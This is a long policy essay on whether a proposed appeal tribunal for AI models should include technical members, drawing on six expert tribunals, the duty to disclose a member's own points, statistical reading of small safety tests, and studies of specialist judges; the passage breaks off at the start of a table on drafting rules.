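P is the yearly chance that a jet hits the site. C is the crash rate per mile flown, N is the number of flights a year, A is the area of the site as a target, and W is the width of the corridor the jets use. R is the share of crashes in which the pilot fails to steer away from the site first.

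The company set C at 2.736 × 10⁻⁸, N at 5,870, A at 0.1337 square miles, W at 10 miles and R at 0.145. These figures give a yearly chance of 0.31 in a million, well under the limit. The value of R came from former Air Force officers who had studied reports of past F-16 accidents. They estimated that the pilot would keep enough control to steer in 90 per cent of crashes, and would avoid the site in 95 per cent of those. By that estimate, the pilot would steer clear of the site in 85.5 per cent of all crashes, leaving 14.5 per cent in which the jet could hit the casks.

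In March 2003 the board raised N to 7,040 and narrowed W to 6 miles. It also refused to give credit for pilots steering away, which amounts to setting R at 1. The yearly chance rose to 4.29 in a million, and the company failed the test.

The company failed because the board rejected its R, the credit for steering. If the board had accepted that R but kept its own figures for N and W, the result would have been 0.62 in a million and the company would have passed. With the company's N and W but no credit for steering, the result would have been 2.15 in a million, and the company would still have failed.

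This was also the finding that most needed technical members. A lawyer could establish by questioning that the 95 per cent figure was an estimate of how pilots behave in an emergency. It is harder to judge whether accident reports written for other purposes can support that precision, and to notice that the whole case depends on the figure. Two of the three members, Peter Lam and Jerry Kline, had scientific training. But the board issued a joint decision, so outsiders cannot tell whether the legal member would have reached the same result alone.

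The company later submitted engineering evidence that a crash was very unlikely to break open a cask. In February 2005 the board accepted this by two votes to one, with Lam, a nuclear engineer, dissenting. The commissioners let the decision stand. The board's two technical members disagreed on a technical question, but seating them put an engineer's objection on the record for the commissioners to consider.

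An AI panel would have to assess similar numbers. A developer might estimate that its filters stop 85 per cent of dangerous requests. The panel would have to find out what that estimate is based on, and whether the model would still be safe enough if the estimate were wrong.

### The European Patent Office's technical boards

The European Patent Office (EPO) also gives technical members the majority, on a much larger scale. Its technical boards hear appeals from applicants whose patents the Office refused, and from either side after a challenge to a granted patent. Under Article 21 of the European Patent Convention, the normal panel has two technical members and one legal member. For some cases, including those a board considers difficult enough, the panel grows to three technical and two legal members. The Administrative Council, on which the member states sit, appoints the members for five-year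 terms, and a yearly scheme divides the cases among the boards.

The European Patent Office (EPO) varies its appeal panels by the type of question. A separate Legal Board of lawyers hears disputes that are mainly about procedure. Appeals over the qualifying exam for patent representatives go to two legal members and one working representative, according to the EPO's (2026) annual report on the boards. An AI tribunal could likewise send disputes about missing notice to lawyers and disputes about test results to a mainly technical panel.

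At the end of 2025 the boards had 112 technical members, 25 legal members and 23 chairs. The technical boards received 1,477 new cases that year and settled 2,646. If three people worked on each settled case and the work fell evenly, each of the 160 members and chairs would have worked on about 50, enough to build the familiarity expected of a specialist tribunal.

Many of the settled cases never needed a ruling, including 768 in which the appellant withdrew after the board sent written comments on the substance. Such comments are useful only if the people writing them understand the technology well enough to convince a specialist that the appeal will fail.

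The boards have also cut the number of cases more than two years old, from 4,208 at the end of 2020 to 234 at the end of 2025. But in physics and electricity, the group that handles most computing inventions, 24.7 per cent of pending cases were more than two years old, compared with 4.4 per cent in chemistry and 5.7 per cent in mechanics. One possible reason is that a chemist with time to spare cannot easily take over a computing case. An AI tribunal that matches members to cases this closely will need more than one person in each specialism.

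### The European Chemicals Agency's Board of Appeal

The Board of Appeal of the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) in Helsinki has three full-time members, only one of whom needs scientific training. ECHA administers REACH, the main EU law on chemicals. Companies that make or import chemicals must register them and supply safety data, and the agency can require more data, including new tests. CHEManager (2013), a trade publication, lists the agency's checks on dossiers and testing proposals among the decisions that companies can appeal. The board also hears some disputes under the separate EU law on biocides, which are products such as disinfectants and insect repellents.

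Three members of the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) Board of Appeal decide each appeal. European Commission (2008) rules require at least one legal member and at least one technical member, and leave the third seat open. The chair must be a lawyer, according to an ECHA decision on appointments. The rules therefore allow a lawyer to sit with two technical members, as on a nuclear board. In 2013, however, CHEManager reported that the board had two full-time lawyers and one full-time technical member.

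According to REACH Online's *Establishment of the Board of Appeal*, the Commission advertises the posts and proposes a list of qualified candidates, from which the agency's governing body, the Management Board, appoints the members. Members serve five-year terms, which can be extended once. Under REACH Online's *Members of the Board of Appeal*, they take no instructions and may not do any other work for the agency.

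The board's alternates are more independent of the agency than its full-time members, who are ECHA staff. A recruitment notice in the Official Journal of the European Union (2020) specifies that alternates are not staff, so a university scientist, for example, could be on call for appeals without joining the regulator. The alternates also make up for the board's small size. In 2020 ECHA warned that the technical member and the second legal member would soon need replacing, and that the board would rely more on alternates. ECHA's *Annual report from the Chairman of the Board of Appeal* (2021) records that a new technical member started in March 2021, that the legal seat was still open in June, and that alternates had been "deeply involved" in the work.

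A full-time board is a large commitment for a caseload of a few dozen appeals a year at most. In 2015 an ECHA working group considered replacing the board with a different structure but found no justification. The group expected the workload to keep growing and wanted to protect the quality of decisions at the lowest cost.

Under REACH, an appeal suspends the contested decision, a rule that would not suit emergency orders against AI models. A company that appeals does not have to run an expensive test, often on animals, while the board considers whether the agency can demand it. Waiting usually does little harm in such a case. But if an appeal automatically suspended an order against a model that helps people grow dangerous viruses, the order would give no protection in the weeks when it was needed most.

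In July 2025 the European Commission proposed moving the agency's founding rules out of REACH and into a separate regulation. The board described here is the one set up under REACH.

### The Transportation Appeal Tribunal of Canada

Canada's Transportation Appeal Tribunal reviews decisions by the Minister of Transport and the Canadian Transportation Agency, such as fines and the suspension of a pilot's licence. Under the *Transportation Appeal Tribunal of Canada Act* (2001), one member with expertise in the relevant part of the transport industry decides the case alone at the first stage. If the dispute is medical, such as whether a pilot is fit to fly, the member must have medical expertise instead.

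Either side can then appeal where the transport laws allow it. Three members normally hear the appeal, and the member who decided the review cannot be one of them. Members must have expertise in the relevant sector, except for the tribunal's chairperson and vice-chairperson, who may sit on any panel. In a medical case, at least one member must have medical expertise. The panel reconsiders the merits using the record of the first hearing, and can hear new evidence if it needs to.

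The Act requires every member to have technical expertise but does not require any of them to be a lawyer. The tribunal compensates with training and staff support. According to the Transportation Appeal Tribunal of Canada's *2024-2025 Annual Report*, new members take a four-day course on subjects such as administrative law and writing decisions, and staff lawyers assist before, during and after hearings. This probably works best when the legal questions are familiar. A panel of engineers would have more difficulty with an AI developer's constitutional objection than with a pilot's challenge to a fine.

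The federal cabinet appoints members for up to seven years. The law requires them to cover the transport sectors collectively, so no member needs to know every sector. The chairperson assigns members to each case. In 2024–25 the tribunal had 37 part-time members and one full-time chairperson. It received 193 new cases: 81 medical, 95 on enforcement and 17 on licensing. It held 28 hearings and issued 18 decisions on reviews and two on appeals. Many of the other cases ended when the parties settled or one side gave way.

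There are fewer hearings than members, so the average part-time member would preside less than once a year. Such a pool costs little and lets members keep working in their industry, but it gives them little practice at judging.

Matching the expert to the case can also cause delay. All the members can work in English, but only 14 can work in French, and those 14 cover only some of the sectors. In March 2025, 40 aviation cases were held up because too few French-speaking members had the right expertise. An AI tribunal would face a similar problem each time it added a requirement for a seat. If a case needs someone who understands cyber attacks, holds a security clearance and has no tie to the developer, even a tribunal with many members may have nobody eligible to hear it.

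The Canadian tribunal shows that a technical body can act quickly when a statute demands it. Canada's shipping law requires it to decide certain applications, heard from one side only, within 24 hours, and it decided 10 of these in 2024–25. One member can meet that deadline far more easily than three people with other jobs.

### India's National Green Tribunal

India's National Green Tribunal hears civil cases about the environment, including appeals against the approval or refusal of projects such as mines and factories. The National Green Tribunal Act of 2010 requires each panel to have as many expert members as judicial members, though India has also allowed single-member benches. If a panel splits evenly, the chairperson hears and decides the case, or passes it to other members if he or she was already on the panel.

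Under the Indian method, an even split between the judge and the expert can be a useful warning, because a third person then has to look at the case again. On a nuclear board, the two technical members can outvote the lawyer and settle the case, at least until the commissioners review it. The drawback of the Indian method is the second hearing, which would be hard to fit into an AI appeal with a 30-day limit.

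The Act defines expertise broadly. A candidate can qualify with advanced scientific or engineering training and long experience in the field, or with long experience in government that includes several years of environmental work. The central government appoints the members. In one round it named two judicial and four expert members, and The Crossbill reports that the new experts included two retired officers of the Indian Forest Service. Such officers know a great deal about forest management, but the administrative route could also admit someone who has never analysed a water sample. A similar clause in an AI law would let a retired official who had managed technology policy fill a technical seat.

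India's National Green Tribunal should have between 10 and 20 judicial members and between 10 and 20 expert members. In December 2025 Mongabay India (2025) reported more than 5,000 pending cases, with six judicial posts and four expert posts empty. Panels need equal numbers of each kind of member, so a shortage of one leaves some of the other without work. In February 2026 the Supreme Court of India (2026) considered a warning that retirements could leave the tribunal with only expert members, which would have stopped it from forming ordinary panels. The court stepped in again that September, keeping two judicial members and one expert in office until the government replaced them (Jain, 2026).

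### The UK's Competition Appeal Tribunal

The Competition Appeal Tribunal seats a legal chair with two "ordinary members", whose backgrounds include economics, business and accountancy. It hears appeals against competition and telecommunications regulators, and claims for damages by people harmed by anti-competitive behaviour. According to the tribunal's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025/2026* (2026), the Lord Chancellor, the minister responsible for the courts, appoints the president and the part-time chairs on the recommendation of an independent commission, and senior judges can nominate other judges as chairs. The business secretary appoints ordinary members for eight years after an open competition.

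The rule reserves two seats for ordinary members but does not require either to be an economist. The tribunal can therefore match members to a case informally, but a party has no right to a panel with a particular skill. This is workable for competition cases, where accountancy or business experience may be as useful as economics. But a panel with an economist and an accountant would also satisfy the rule in a dispute over an AI model's biological risks, and nobody on it could interpret the test results.

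In the year to March 2026 the tribunal issued 90 judgments and made 414 orders. Only 25 of the judgments dealt with the main issues in a case, while 45 were about procedure and 20 about secondary matters such as legal costs. It carried 268 cases into the next year. Most of its cases are damages claims on behalf of large groups, and it gave judgment in only one merger case. The tribunal and the body that supports it cost about £7 million, or roughly £280,000 for each judgment on a main issue. This figure is only a rough guide to the cost of a standing specialist tribunal, since a single trial can last weeks.

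Parliament has kept adding to the tribunal's work, which now includes challenges to decisions about government subsidies, appeals against the new football regulator, and challenges under the 2024 law on digital markets. A government could add AI appeals in the same way instead of setting up a new body. The tribunal would still need new members. It made no appointments in 2025–26 and plans to recruit in 2027.

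### How the six compare

The table sets out the six panels. "Legal" and "technical" refer to members who vote.

| Tribunal | Main disputes | Panel | Who appoints members | Caseload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear licensing boards | Licences for nuclear facilities | 1 legal, 2 technical | NRC | Small; the NRC expects more applications |
| EPO technical boards | Refused and contested patents | 2 technical, 1 legal; 3 and 2 in some cases | Administrative Council | 1,477 new and 2,646 settled in 2025 |
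| ECHA Board of Appeal | Demands for safety data and tests on chemicals | Legal chair, at least 1 technical, third seat open | Management Board, from the Commission's list | A few dozen new appeals a year at most |
| Transportation Appeal Tribunal of Canada | Transport fines, licences and medical fitness | 1 expert on review; normally 3 on appeal | Federal cabinet | 193 new cases and 20 decisions on reviews and appeals in 2024–25 |
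| India's National Green Tribunal | Environmental claims and project approvals | Equal numbers of judicial and expert members | Central government | Over 5,000 pending in late 2025 |
| UK Competition Appeal Tribunal | Competition, subsidies and damages claims | Legal chair, 2 ordinary members | Lord Chancellor and judges (chairs); business secretary (ordinary members) | 90 judgments in 2025–26; 268 cases carried forward |

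The nuclear boards most resemble a body that would hear appeals over AI models. They decide whether a dangerous technology is safe enough to license, work with estimates of rare disasters, and often have to judge a company's claim that a safeguard will work. The chemicals board is a close second because it typically hears companies dispute a regulator's demand for tests. But it usually decides what evidence a company must supply, not whether that evidence proves something is safe.

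The comparison with nuclear licensing is weakest on speed. A reactor design stays much the same for years, while a developer can patch a model during the hearing. Even the fastest nuclear track is expected to take several months, whereas the FRONTIER Act would allow 30 days. An AI panel would also have less past data to work from. The Skull Valley board could start from a crash rate because the Air Force had been flying F-16s for many years and counting the accidents. Nobody has a comparable record for a model released last week, so an AI panel would have to rely more on its members' judgment about tests.

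Secrecy would also be harder to manage for an AI tribunal than for a nuclear board, which can discuss most of a safety case in public. In an AI case, the key evidence may be a working method for getting past the safeguards, and even a detailed written ruling could help someone repeat it. The Canadian tribunal can close a hearing to protect confidential business information or the public interest, and a similar power would protect some of this evidence. The AI tribunal's members would still have to see the evidence themselves, so its scientists would need security clearances.

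Utah could bring the Skull Valley case because nuclear law lets people affected by a licence contest it, whereas the FRONTIER Act's hearing would be for the developer alone.

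## What a technical member changes in a decision

A technical member's training can affect how they read the file, question witnesses and vote, and how the panel writes its reasons. A tribunal can also get technical help from non-voting experts, often more cheaply. Whether to make an expert a voting member depends on how much influence the expert should have and how much of the advice the parties can see and answer.

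### From the file to the written reasons

A technical member can notice faults in the file that a lawyer would miss. Krajewski's *On crosswords and jigsaw puzzles* compares the EU courts, whose judges are generalists, with the European chemicals agency's Board of Appeal, which has one technical member. Krajewski argues that specialists hold some of their knowledge tacitly and cannot easily pass it on to generalists, especially in writing. A lawyer can check whether a scientific argument is consistent but may not see that it depends on a weak study.

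In one appeal, companies contested the agency's demand for more tests on whether certain aluminium salts damage genes. The board judged the companies' laboratory studies more reliable, because the ones the agency used had gaps in their reporting and departed from international test guidelines. The agency had admitted these faults, but the board found that it had not drawn the right conclusions from them.

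The EU courts had more trouble with a dispute over how dangerous a chemical mixture was to aquatic life. They sensibly held that a regulator must consider every relevant factor, and ruled against the European Commission because it had ignored the mixture's low solubility. The legal scholar Leonelli doubted that the Commission could have included solubility without choosing a different scientific method. A later ruling by the EU's General Court implied that it could. Krajewski does not try to settle the point, which needs specialist knowledge that the judges also lacked.

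At the hearing, the technical member can test what the witnesses say. Hinchliffe (2014), a senior judge in the UK tribunals that hear mental health cases, describes an old-age psychiatrist hearing the case of a schoolgirl with anorexia. The psychiatrist is not an expert on anorexia but knows enough to question the doctor treating the girl. An AI panel could likewise use a member who has tested other kinds of models than the one in dispute.

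Lawyers find it harder to spot flaws in a technical report, especially when it comes from a respected source. *Current state*, a review of research on DNA evidence, describes work by de Roo and colleagues in which judges, prosecutors and defence lawyers struggled to recognise flawed forensic reports and examined those from well-known institutions less closely. A panel of lawyers might likewise examine a test report less closely if it came from a government laboratory or a famous developer.

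Good cross-examination by the opposing side can do some of the technical member's work. In *Individual versus group decision making*, an experiment with mock jurors, cross-examination that exposed a weak study's flaws made the jurors more sensitive to the quality of the evidence, partly because their discussions became more productive. Some earlier experiments found no benefit. Cross-examination also fails when both sides overlook a fault or neither wants to mention it. For example, a regulator and a developer might both rely on the same flawed set of test questions.

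During deliberation, the technical member can correct colleagues who have misunderstood the evidence. The member also makes it easier for the panel to reject an expert's opinion. Hinchliffe (2013) cites an English appeal judge's view that a tribunal without its own expertise would struggle to defend arbitrarily rejecting unchallenged technical evidence. Higher courts defer more to a tribunal that rejects an opinion in its own field.

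A technical specialist's vote matters most when the specialist and the lawyers disagree. The lawyers can set aside an adviser's warning without telling anyone, but a voting member can dissent in public, as a nuclear engineer did in the Skull Valley case.

Expertise can also improve the written reasons. In another chemicals appeal, a substance had caused tumours in rodents, and the company argued that they arose through a receptor that humans do not have. The board examined the studies, found that they did not settle the question, and explained that scientists could reasonably disagree. It upheld the agency's concern because the rules treat such tumours as relevant to humans unless there is strong evidence that they are not. In a similar case, the General Court stressed that the agency's opinion was plausible but did not indicate whether the company's doubts were reasonable.

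Krajewski calls the board's approach "informed" deference. This approach is more useful to the losing side, because a developer that learns its evidence was reasonable but incomplete knows which test to run next.

### Advice from people without a vote

According to Hinchliffe, medieval courts put people with specialist knowledge on juries, later courts called them as witnesses, and modern tribunals made them decision-makers again, as members of the bench. Courts and tribunals still use several other arrangements.

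Some courts have an assessor sit beside the judge as an adviser, as English courts do in discrimination cases. This suits a court that needs a specialist only occasionally, but the parties may not learn what the assessor said unless the judge tells them.

A tribunal can instead appoint its own expert to write a report. Rule 34 in Scottish arbitration law requires that the parties have a reasonable opportunity to comment on a written opinion, or to hear an oral one and question the expert. Mondaq's *The Use of Tribunal-Appointed Experts in International Commercial Arbitration* warns that such experts may still communicate with the tribunal in private. Appointing an expert can also delay the decision, which is partly why the chemicals board does not commission expert opinions. Finding and briefing a neutral AI specialist could use up much of a 30-day appeal.

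Most tribunals rely mainly on experts whom the parties choose and pay. Both sides can see and challenge this evidence, but the richer side can buy more of it. The Administrative Review Tribunal (2026) in Australia requires each party to give its expert a copy of the tribunal's rules on expert evidence. The tribunal can also hear two or more experts together so they can question and comment on each other's evidence. A joint hearing like this would help a panel see where the regulator's testers and the developer's engineers disagree.

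A staff scientist's influence on a decision is harder for the parties to see than a technical member's. A US programme that began in 2011 steered patent cases to judges who had volunteered for them and gave those judges money to hire scientifically trained law clerks. Semet (2019), in *Specialized Trial Courts in Patent Litigation*, points out that a clerk's scientific skills could influence a ruling without appearing in the data on judges. The parties have trouble seeing this influence too, because they do not know what the clerk told the judge.

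Finally, an outside "friend of the court" can submit a written argument. This takes little work for the tribunal, but well-organised interests write many of the briefs. *Expertise, Experience, and Ideology on Specialized Courts* (Miller and Curry, 2009) cites a count of briefs in 11 US Supreme Court patent cases between 1980 and 2003: 82 favoured patent protection and 48 opposed it. In an AI appeal, many briefs would probably come from other developers and from advocacy groups.

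| Source of expertise | Influence on the outcome | What the parties can see | Cost and delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting technical member | A vote and a share in writing the reasons | Questions at the hearing and the reasons, but not the deliberations | Salary or daily fee; no extra stage in the case |
| Assessor | Advice that the voting members can reject | Often little, unless the panel discloses the advice | Fee for one specialist's time |
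| Expert appointed by the tribunal | Often strong, because neither side chose the expert | The report, if the rules require disclosure | Fee, plus time for the report and replies |
| Parties' own experts | Depends on how well they persuade the panel | All the evidence, except secret material | Mostly paid by the parties; longer hearings |
| Staff scientists | Potentially strong, through briefings and drafts | Usually nothing | Salaries, spread over many cases |
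| Friend of the court | Usually small | The whole brief | Time to read and answer it |

An AI appeal panel can combine a technical member with staff scientists, assessors and the parties' experts, and it would still need those experts to explain how the model was built and tested. A staff scientist or assessor may understand the tests just as well as a technical member, but only a voting member has to sign the decision, defend it in the reasons and share responsibility for the result.

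### The duty to disclose a new point

Private deliberation can be unfair if a member raises something the parties never heard. The rule against this follows from the right to a hearing. In *Kanda v Government of the Federation of Malaysia* (1962), quoted in a Legal Action Group guide to tribunal practice, Lord Denning said that a person must know the evidence against them and have a fair chance to correct or contradict it.

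English law lets members use their specialist knowledge to weigh the evidence, but they must disclose any important new point that knowledge raises. In a leading case, *Butterfield and Creasy v Secretary of State for Defence* (2002), a tribunal with a medical member had rejected a claim for an armed forces disability pension. Mr Justice Park said that a medical member who notices an objection to the claim that the government has not raised must mention it, since medical knowledge is the reason for the appointment. If the point is new and could decide the case, the tribunal must also explain it to the claimant and allow a realistic opportunity to consider it.

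The Court of Appeal had dealt with a similar problem in *Richardson v Solihull Metropolitan Borough Council* (1998), which concerned a child with special educational needs. The tribunal rejected both the council's proposed school and the parents' choice, then relied on its members' own knowledge to conclude that a suitable school existed elsewhere. One appeal judge warned specialist members not to "give evidence to themselves" that the parties could not challenge.

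It can be hard to tell when a technical member has gone beyond using general expertise to understand the evidence. In *Fox v Wellfair Ltd* (1981), the Court of Appeal distinguished between an expert arbitrator's general knowledge, which the arbitrator may use for that purpose, and knowledge of particular facts about the case, which the arbitrator must disclose. In *Checkpoint Ltd v Strathclyde Pension Fund* (2003), the same court accepted that this distinction is not always easy to apply.

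In a hypothetical AI appeal, a member who spots an arithmetical error in the test report is weighing evidence that both sides already have. A member who remembers from a previous job that the developer's filter failed a similar test has a new fact, which the parties must be told about. That knowledge may also be a reason for the member not to sit.

A technical member should not test the model alone, either. Estates Gazette describes a 2015 case, *Irwell Valley Housing Association v O'Grady*, in which an expert property tribunal used a comparison that neither side had mentioned. The higher tribunal ruled that the expert tribunal could not do its own research after the hearing to fill gaps in the evidence.

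If a member first discloses specialist knowledge during the deliberations, it is too late for the parties to respond. In an unnamed decision of January 1993, a UK Social Security Commissioner set aside a ruling because a member had shared such knowledge without giving the claimant's representative a chance to comment. The Commissioner accepted that members could offer specialist knowledge, provided they did so at the hearing.

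The safest practice is for members to disclose their own expert views even when the rule may not require it. Hinchliffe suggests that a member should ideally warn the parties before rejecting a party's evidence because of his or her own expert view, since that view may be mistaken or out of date. This is a serious risk in AI, where a member who last tested models two years ago may not know what current ones can do. In an urgent appeal, the chair could send both sides a short written question and give them 48 hours to answer. If the question would reveal a way around a model's safeguards, it could go only to representatives cleared to see such material.

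### Six dangerous tasks out of 20

Suppose a licence allows a model to complete no more than 20 per cent of a set of hazardous tasks. The regulator's testers give it 20 tasks, it completes six, or 30 per cent, and the regulator blocks the model. The 95 per cent confidence interval, calculated with the Wilson method, a standard one for small samples, runs from roughly 15 to 52 per cent. This is the range of underlying rates that fit the result reasonably well, where the underlying rate is the share the model would complete of an unlimited number of similar tasks.

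A lawyer deciding alone might uphold the order because 30 is more than 20. Another might lift it, reasoning that the regulator has not proved its case because the interval includes 20. Both may be wrong. The first lawyer has to establish whether the licence limits the observed score or the underlying rate. If it limits the score, the model has failed and the interval is irrelevant. The legal member should lead on this question because it is about interpreting the licence.

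If the licence limits the underlying rate, the second lawyer has mistaken a lack of proof that the model is over the limit for proof that it is under it. The interval also includes 50 per cent. A model with an underlying rate of exactly 20 per cent would complete six or more tasks about one time in five, so chance could explain the result. But a model with an underlying rate of 30 per cent would complete four or fewer, and appear to comply, about 24 per cent of the time.

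The outcome can then depend on the standard of proof. Suppose that, before the test, the panel treats every underlying rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely. After six successes in 20 tasks, the probability that the rate exceeds 20 per cent is about 89 per cent. That would be enough if the regulator had to show that a breach was more likely than not, but not if it had to be 95 per cent sure. A technical member can calculate this probability, and a legal member can say which standard applies.

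The technical member would next ask for more tests. If the model completed 30 of 100 tasks, the observed rate would be the same, but the interval would narrow to about 22 to 40 per cent and exclude the limit. The member would also ask whether the original 20 tasks were really separate. If the testers wrote five tasks and used four wordings of each, the sample would provide much less evidence than 20 separate tasks.

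Many AI researchers would not have calculated an interval. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, cites a finding that only 16 per cent of more than 400 papers on AI tests reported any statistics. Arawjo's own software does not calculate statistics for fewer than 15 items, so 20 is close to the minimum. The review *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) reports that the simplest intervals can be inaccurate for 100 items or fewer. In this example, the simplest method gives about 10 to 50 per cent.

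A score that seems to pass comfortably also needs careful checking. *Statistical Confidence in Functional Correctness* (2026) describes a system for estimating cargo space that was 83 per cent accurate against a requirement of 70 per cent. When the researchers allowed for variation in its results, it was barely above the minimum.

Weak prompting can make a dangerous model look safe. The testers may have asked each question once, in plain words, without giving the model software tools, whereas a determined attacker would try harder. If better prompts raised the result to eight out of 20, the confidence interval would be about 22 to 61 per cent, and the evidence against the model would be much stronger. The testers should repeat all 20 tasks with the new prompts, because repeating only the 14 failures could raise the score but never lower it.

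The test may also be contaminated, meaning the model saw the questions or answers during training. Suppose the answers to three of the six completed tasks were already online. Without those three, the model completed 3 of 17, or about 18 per cent, which is under the limit. The panel should check the 14 failed tasks too, because removing only successes would favour the developer.

A developer that shows its model memorised the test answers may still lose the appeal. If the test was meant to measure whether the model could solve new problems, memorisation is a good reason to discount the result. But if the licence is about what the model gives its users, dangerous instructions are still a risk when the model has memorised them, unless users could have found them just as easily elsewhere.

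| Result | Observed rate | Approximate 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| 6 of 20 | 30 per cent | 15 to 52 per cent |
| 30 of 100 | 30 per cent | 22 to 40 per cent |
| 8 of 20, after better prompting | 40 per cent | 22 to 61 per cent |
| 3 of 17, without contaminated tasks | 18 per cent | 6 to 41 per cent |

The member should also ask who marked the answers, because testers often use another AI model. Arawjo found that calculating statistics directly from an AI model's marks produces too many false findings, even when those marks agree closely with human ones. With only 20 answers, human specialists can and should mark them all, because one marking error changes the score by 5 percentage points.

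Under the disclosure rule, the panel would have to put these questions to both sides if nobody had raised them. A panel with merits review powers could then keep the model blocked for two weeks while the regulator ran 80 more tasks, using prompts that both sides had seen.

### Whether specialists decide better

The best evidence comes from US patent law, because judges with different training decide similar questions and a single court, the Federal Circuit, hears the appeals. Sipe (2018), in *Experts, Generalists, Laypeople -- and the Federal Circuit*, examined more than 2,000 of that court's orders and opinions on whether patents were valid. The Federal Circuit upheld the findings of the patent office's appeal board, whose judges have technical and scientific expertise, more often than those of trial judges, and the difference was clearest on questions of fact. Trial judges' previous experience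 with patent cases had no apparent effect on how often their findings were upheld.

The court upheld jury findings most often, even though jurors usually have no training in law or technology, so the rate at which it upheld findings is probably a poor measure of technical correctness. Sipe thinks the appeal judges are showing juries the same respect that they receive in other areas of law, and are placing more faith in the board's scientific expertise. On that reading, the rates reflect how much the Federal Circuit trusts each decision-maker.

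There is less research on judges with technical degrees. Written Description (2011), a patent law blog, describes a study by W. Michael Schuster that identified 28 judges with science or engineering degrees in a database of 617. Schuster found 19 rulings by eight of these judges on the meaning of patents, and the Federal Circuit was no less likely to overturn them than other judges' rulings. With only 19 rulings, the study could easily have missed a real difference.

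Barnes (2013), in *Technically Speaking, Does It Matter?*, studied Federal Circuit cases about whether a patent described its invention properly. Judges with technical training were more likely than their colleagues to reverse the lower court, but not significantly more likely to find the patent invalid. Technical training may make judges more willing to disagree with the lower court without making them favor either side.

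Other studies look at experience instead of degrees, and their findings conflict. According to Semet, Schwartz's *Practice Makes Perfect?* found that the Federal Circuit was no less likely to overturn trial judges' interpretations of patents when the judges had more experience. Kesan and Ball, whose work Semet also reviews, estimated that patent infringement rulings had a 45 per cent chance of reversal when the judge had little patent experience and a 15 per cent chance when the judge had a lot.

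Semet's own study covered 434 appealed rulings from the first five years of the patent programme. After allowing for the legal issue, the type of technology and other factors, Semet found no significant difference in reversal rates between judges in the programme and other judges. Matching similar cases from the two groups gave the same result. However, the Federal Circuit was 11 per cent less likely to overturn judges who had previously sat on it as temporary members. Other researchers found a similar pattern and attributed it to personal relationships with the appeal judges, so reversal rates may partly reflect those relationships.

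**Speed.** The clearest evidence of faster decisions comes from the same programme. Semet reports a finding by the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the US federal courts, that judges in the programme finished cases 8 per cent faster than others. This is a modest gain, about two and a half days in a 30-day appeal. The judges had chosen to hear patent cases and few had science degrees, so a technical member might save more time or less.

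**Consistency.** Miller and Curry's results suggest that technical training can increase disagreement. They studied 324 votes by 21 Federal Circuit judges in 108 cases about whether an invention was too obvious to patent. They counted as experts the judges who had a technical degree and had worked as patent lawyers. They estimated that an expert appointed by President Clinton would vote against a patent about 55 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for an expert appointed by President Reagan. For non-experts, the figures were 33 and 49 per cent. The gap was wider among experts, and it ran in the direction their politics would predict.

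Miller and Curry think specialists can connect a technical dispute to their wider beliefs more easily than other judges can. But their study is small, they chose a question on which they expected political differences to be easiest to find, and the estimated ranges for experts and non-experts overlap. The experts in the study had also been patent lawyers, so the effect may come from that career rather than from a science degree.

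Reversal rates measure correctness poorly. Losing parties tend to appeal close cases, and patent owners often choose which court to sue in, so the cases that reach the Federal Circuit are not a fair sample. That court may itself be wrong. It also gives special weight to facts found by expert agencies, and IPWatchdog's *Assessing PTAB Bias Via Analysis of 'Dueling Expert' IPRs* (2023) points out that when experts disagree, some evidence almost always supports the agency's choice.

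The results of these studies also depend on the researcher's choices. Semet notes that one study left out the cases in which the Federal Circuit upheld a ruling without giving reasons, which made reversals seem more common. *Empirical Analyses of Judicial Opinions* (2016) examines how such choices change the results.

Research on the chemicals board cannot settle the matter either. Krajewski compares how the board and the EU courts reason, but has no independent list of right answers to check them against. In a report published by ECHA, the board's chair described two court challenges. In one, the challenger argued that the board demanded too much of the agency, and in the other, that it did not examine the agency's decision in enough detail. These opposing complaints could mean that the board is balanced or that it makes both kinds of mistake.

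An experiment could measure correctness more directly. In the mock-jury study, the researchers knew which verdicts were scientifically accurate because they had written the evidence. A government could do the same before it sets up an AI appeal body. It could give panels with and without technical members the same invented test records, some with hidden errors and some without, and compare how many errors each kind of panel finds and how often it rejects good evidence.

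### Objections to technical members

Critics worry that technical members will be biased towards their own discipline. Krajewski notes that some experts act on early signs of danger while others want relatively strong evidence, and that this choice is partly a value judgement. In an AI appeal, a security specialist might assume that attackers will eventually get past any filter, while a machine-learning engineer might put more trust in average test scores. Lawyers have habits of mind too, but a specialist can more easily present a preference as a technical fact. Two technical members from different fields would be more likely to notice each other's assumptions than two from the same field.

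Technical members may also be too close to industry, because many AI specialists have ties to developers. Conflict rules can exclude someone with a direct interest in the case, but they can't remove every sympathy that comes from years in the same profession.

Another objection is that the technical member becomes a private expert witness whom nobody can cross-examine. In *Southall v General Medical Council* (2010), a doctor's lawyer argued that the court should give less weight to a disciplinary panel because none of its members came from the doctor's specialty. Lord Justice Leveson saw a danger in including a member from the same field, because neither side could challenge that member's opinion. He preferred the parties to call expert witnesses on specialist questions.

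The disclosure rule answers much of this objection, but it works only if members recognise when they are relying on something new. That is also a reason not to match the expert too closely to the case. Someone who has spent years on the safeguard in dispute may have a firm opinion before the hearing starts, whereas someone who knows how to test AI models in general can ask good questions and leave the details to the witnesses. However, a panel without a specialist in that safeguard may miss a subtle fault.

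Lawyers on the panel may defer too much to the technical member because they are reluctant to argue about statistics with a statistician, and a unanimous decision would hide this. To counter it, each member could write down a provisional view before the panel meets. One of the lawyers could also draft the technical part of the reasons, with corrections from the technical member, because a lawyer who cannot explain the finding has probably not understood it well enough to agree with it.

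The courts may then defer to the panel as well. Hinchliffe quotes Lady Hale, a senior UK judge, who said that an expert tribunal has probably understood its specialised law correctly and that courts should approach appeals from it with caution. The Legal Action Group guide expresses doubt that judges always follow this advice, but when they do, a technical member's mistake could survive both the panel and the appeal. The more courts defer to a panel's expertise, the more clearly its reasons need to separate what its members checked from what they accepted on the regulator's word.

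## How to write a rule that reserves technical seats

A legislature can provide for technical members in four main ways. It can require one on every panel, require a minimum number in the pool, tell the person who picks each panel to "have regard to" expertise, or allow the tribunal to appoint experts. Only the first guarantees that someone with technical training votes on every appeal. The wording in the table is illustrative.

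| Pattern | Typical wording | What it guarantees | Easiest way around it |
|---|---|---|---|
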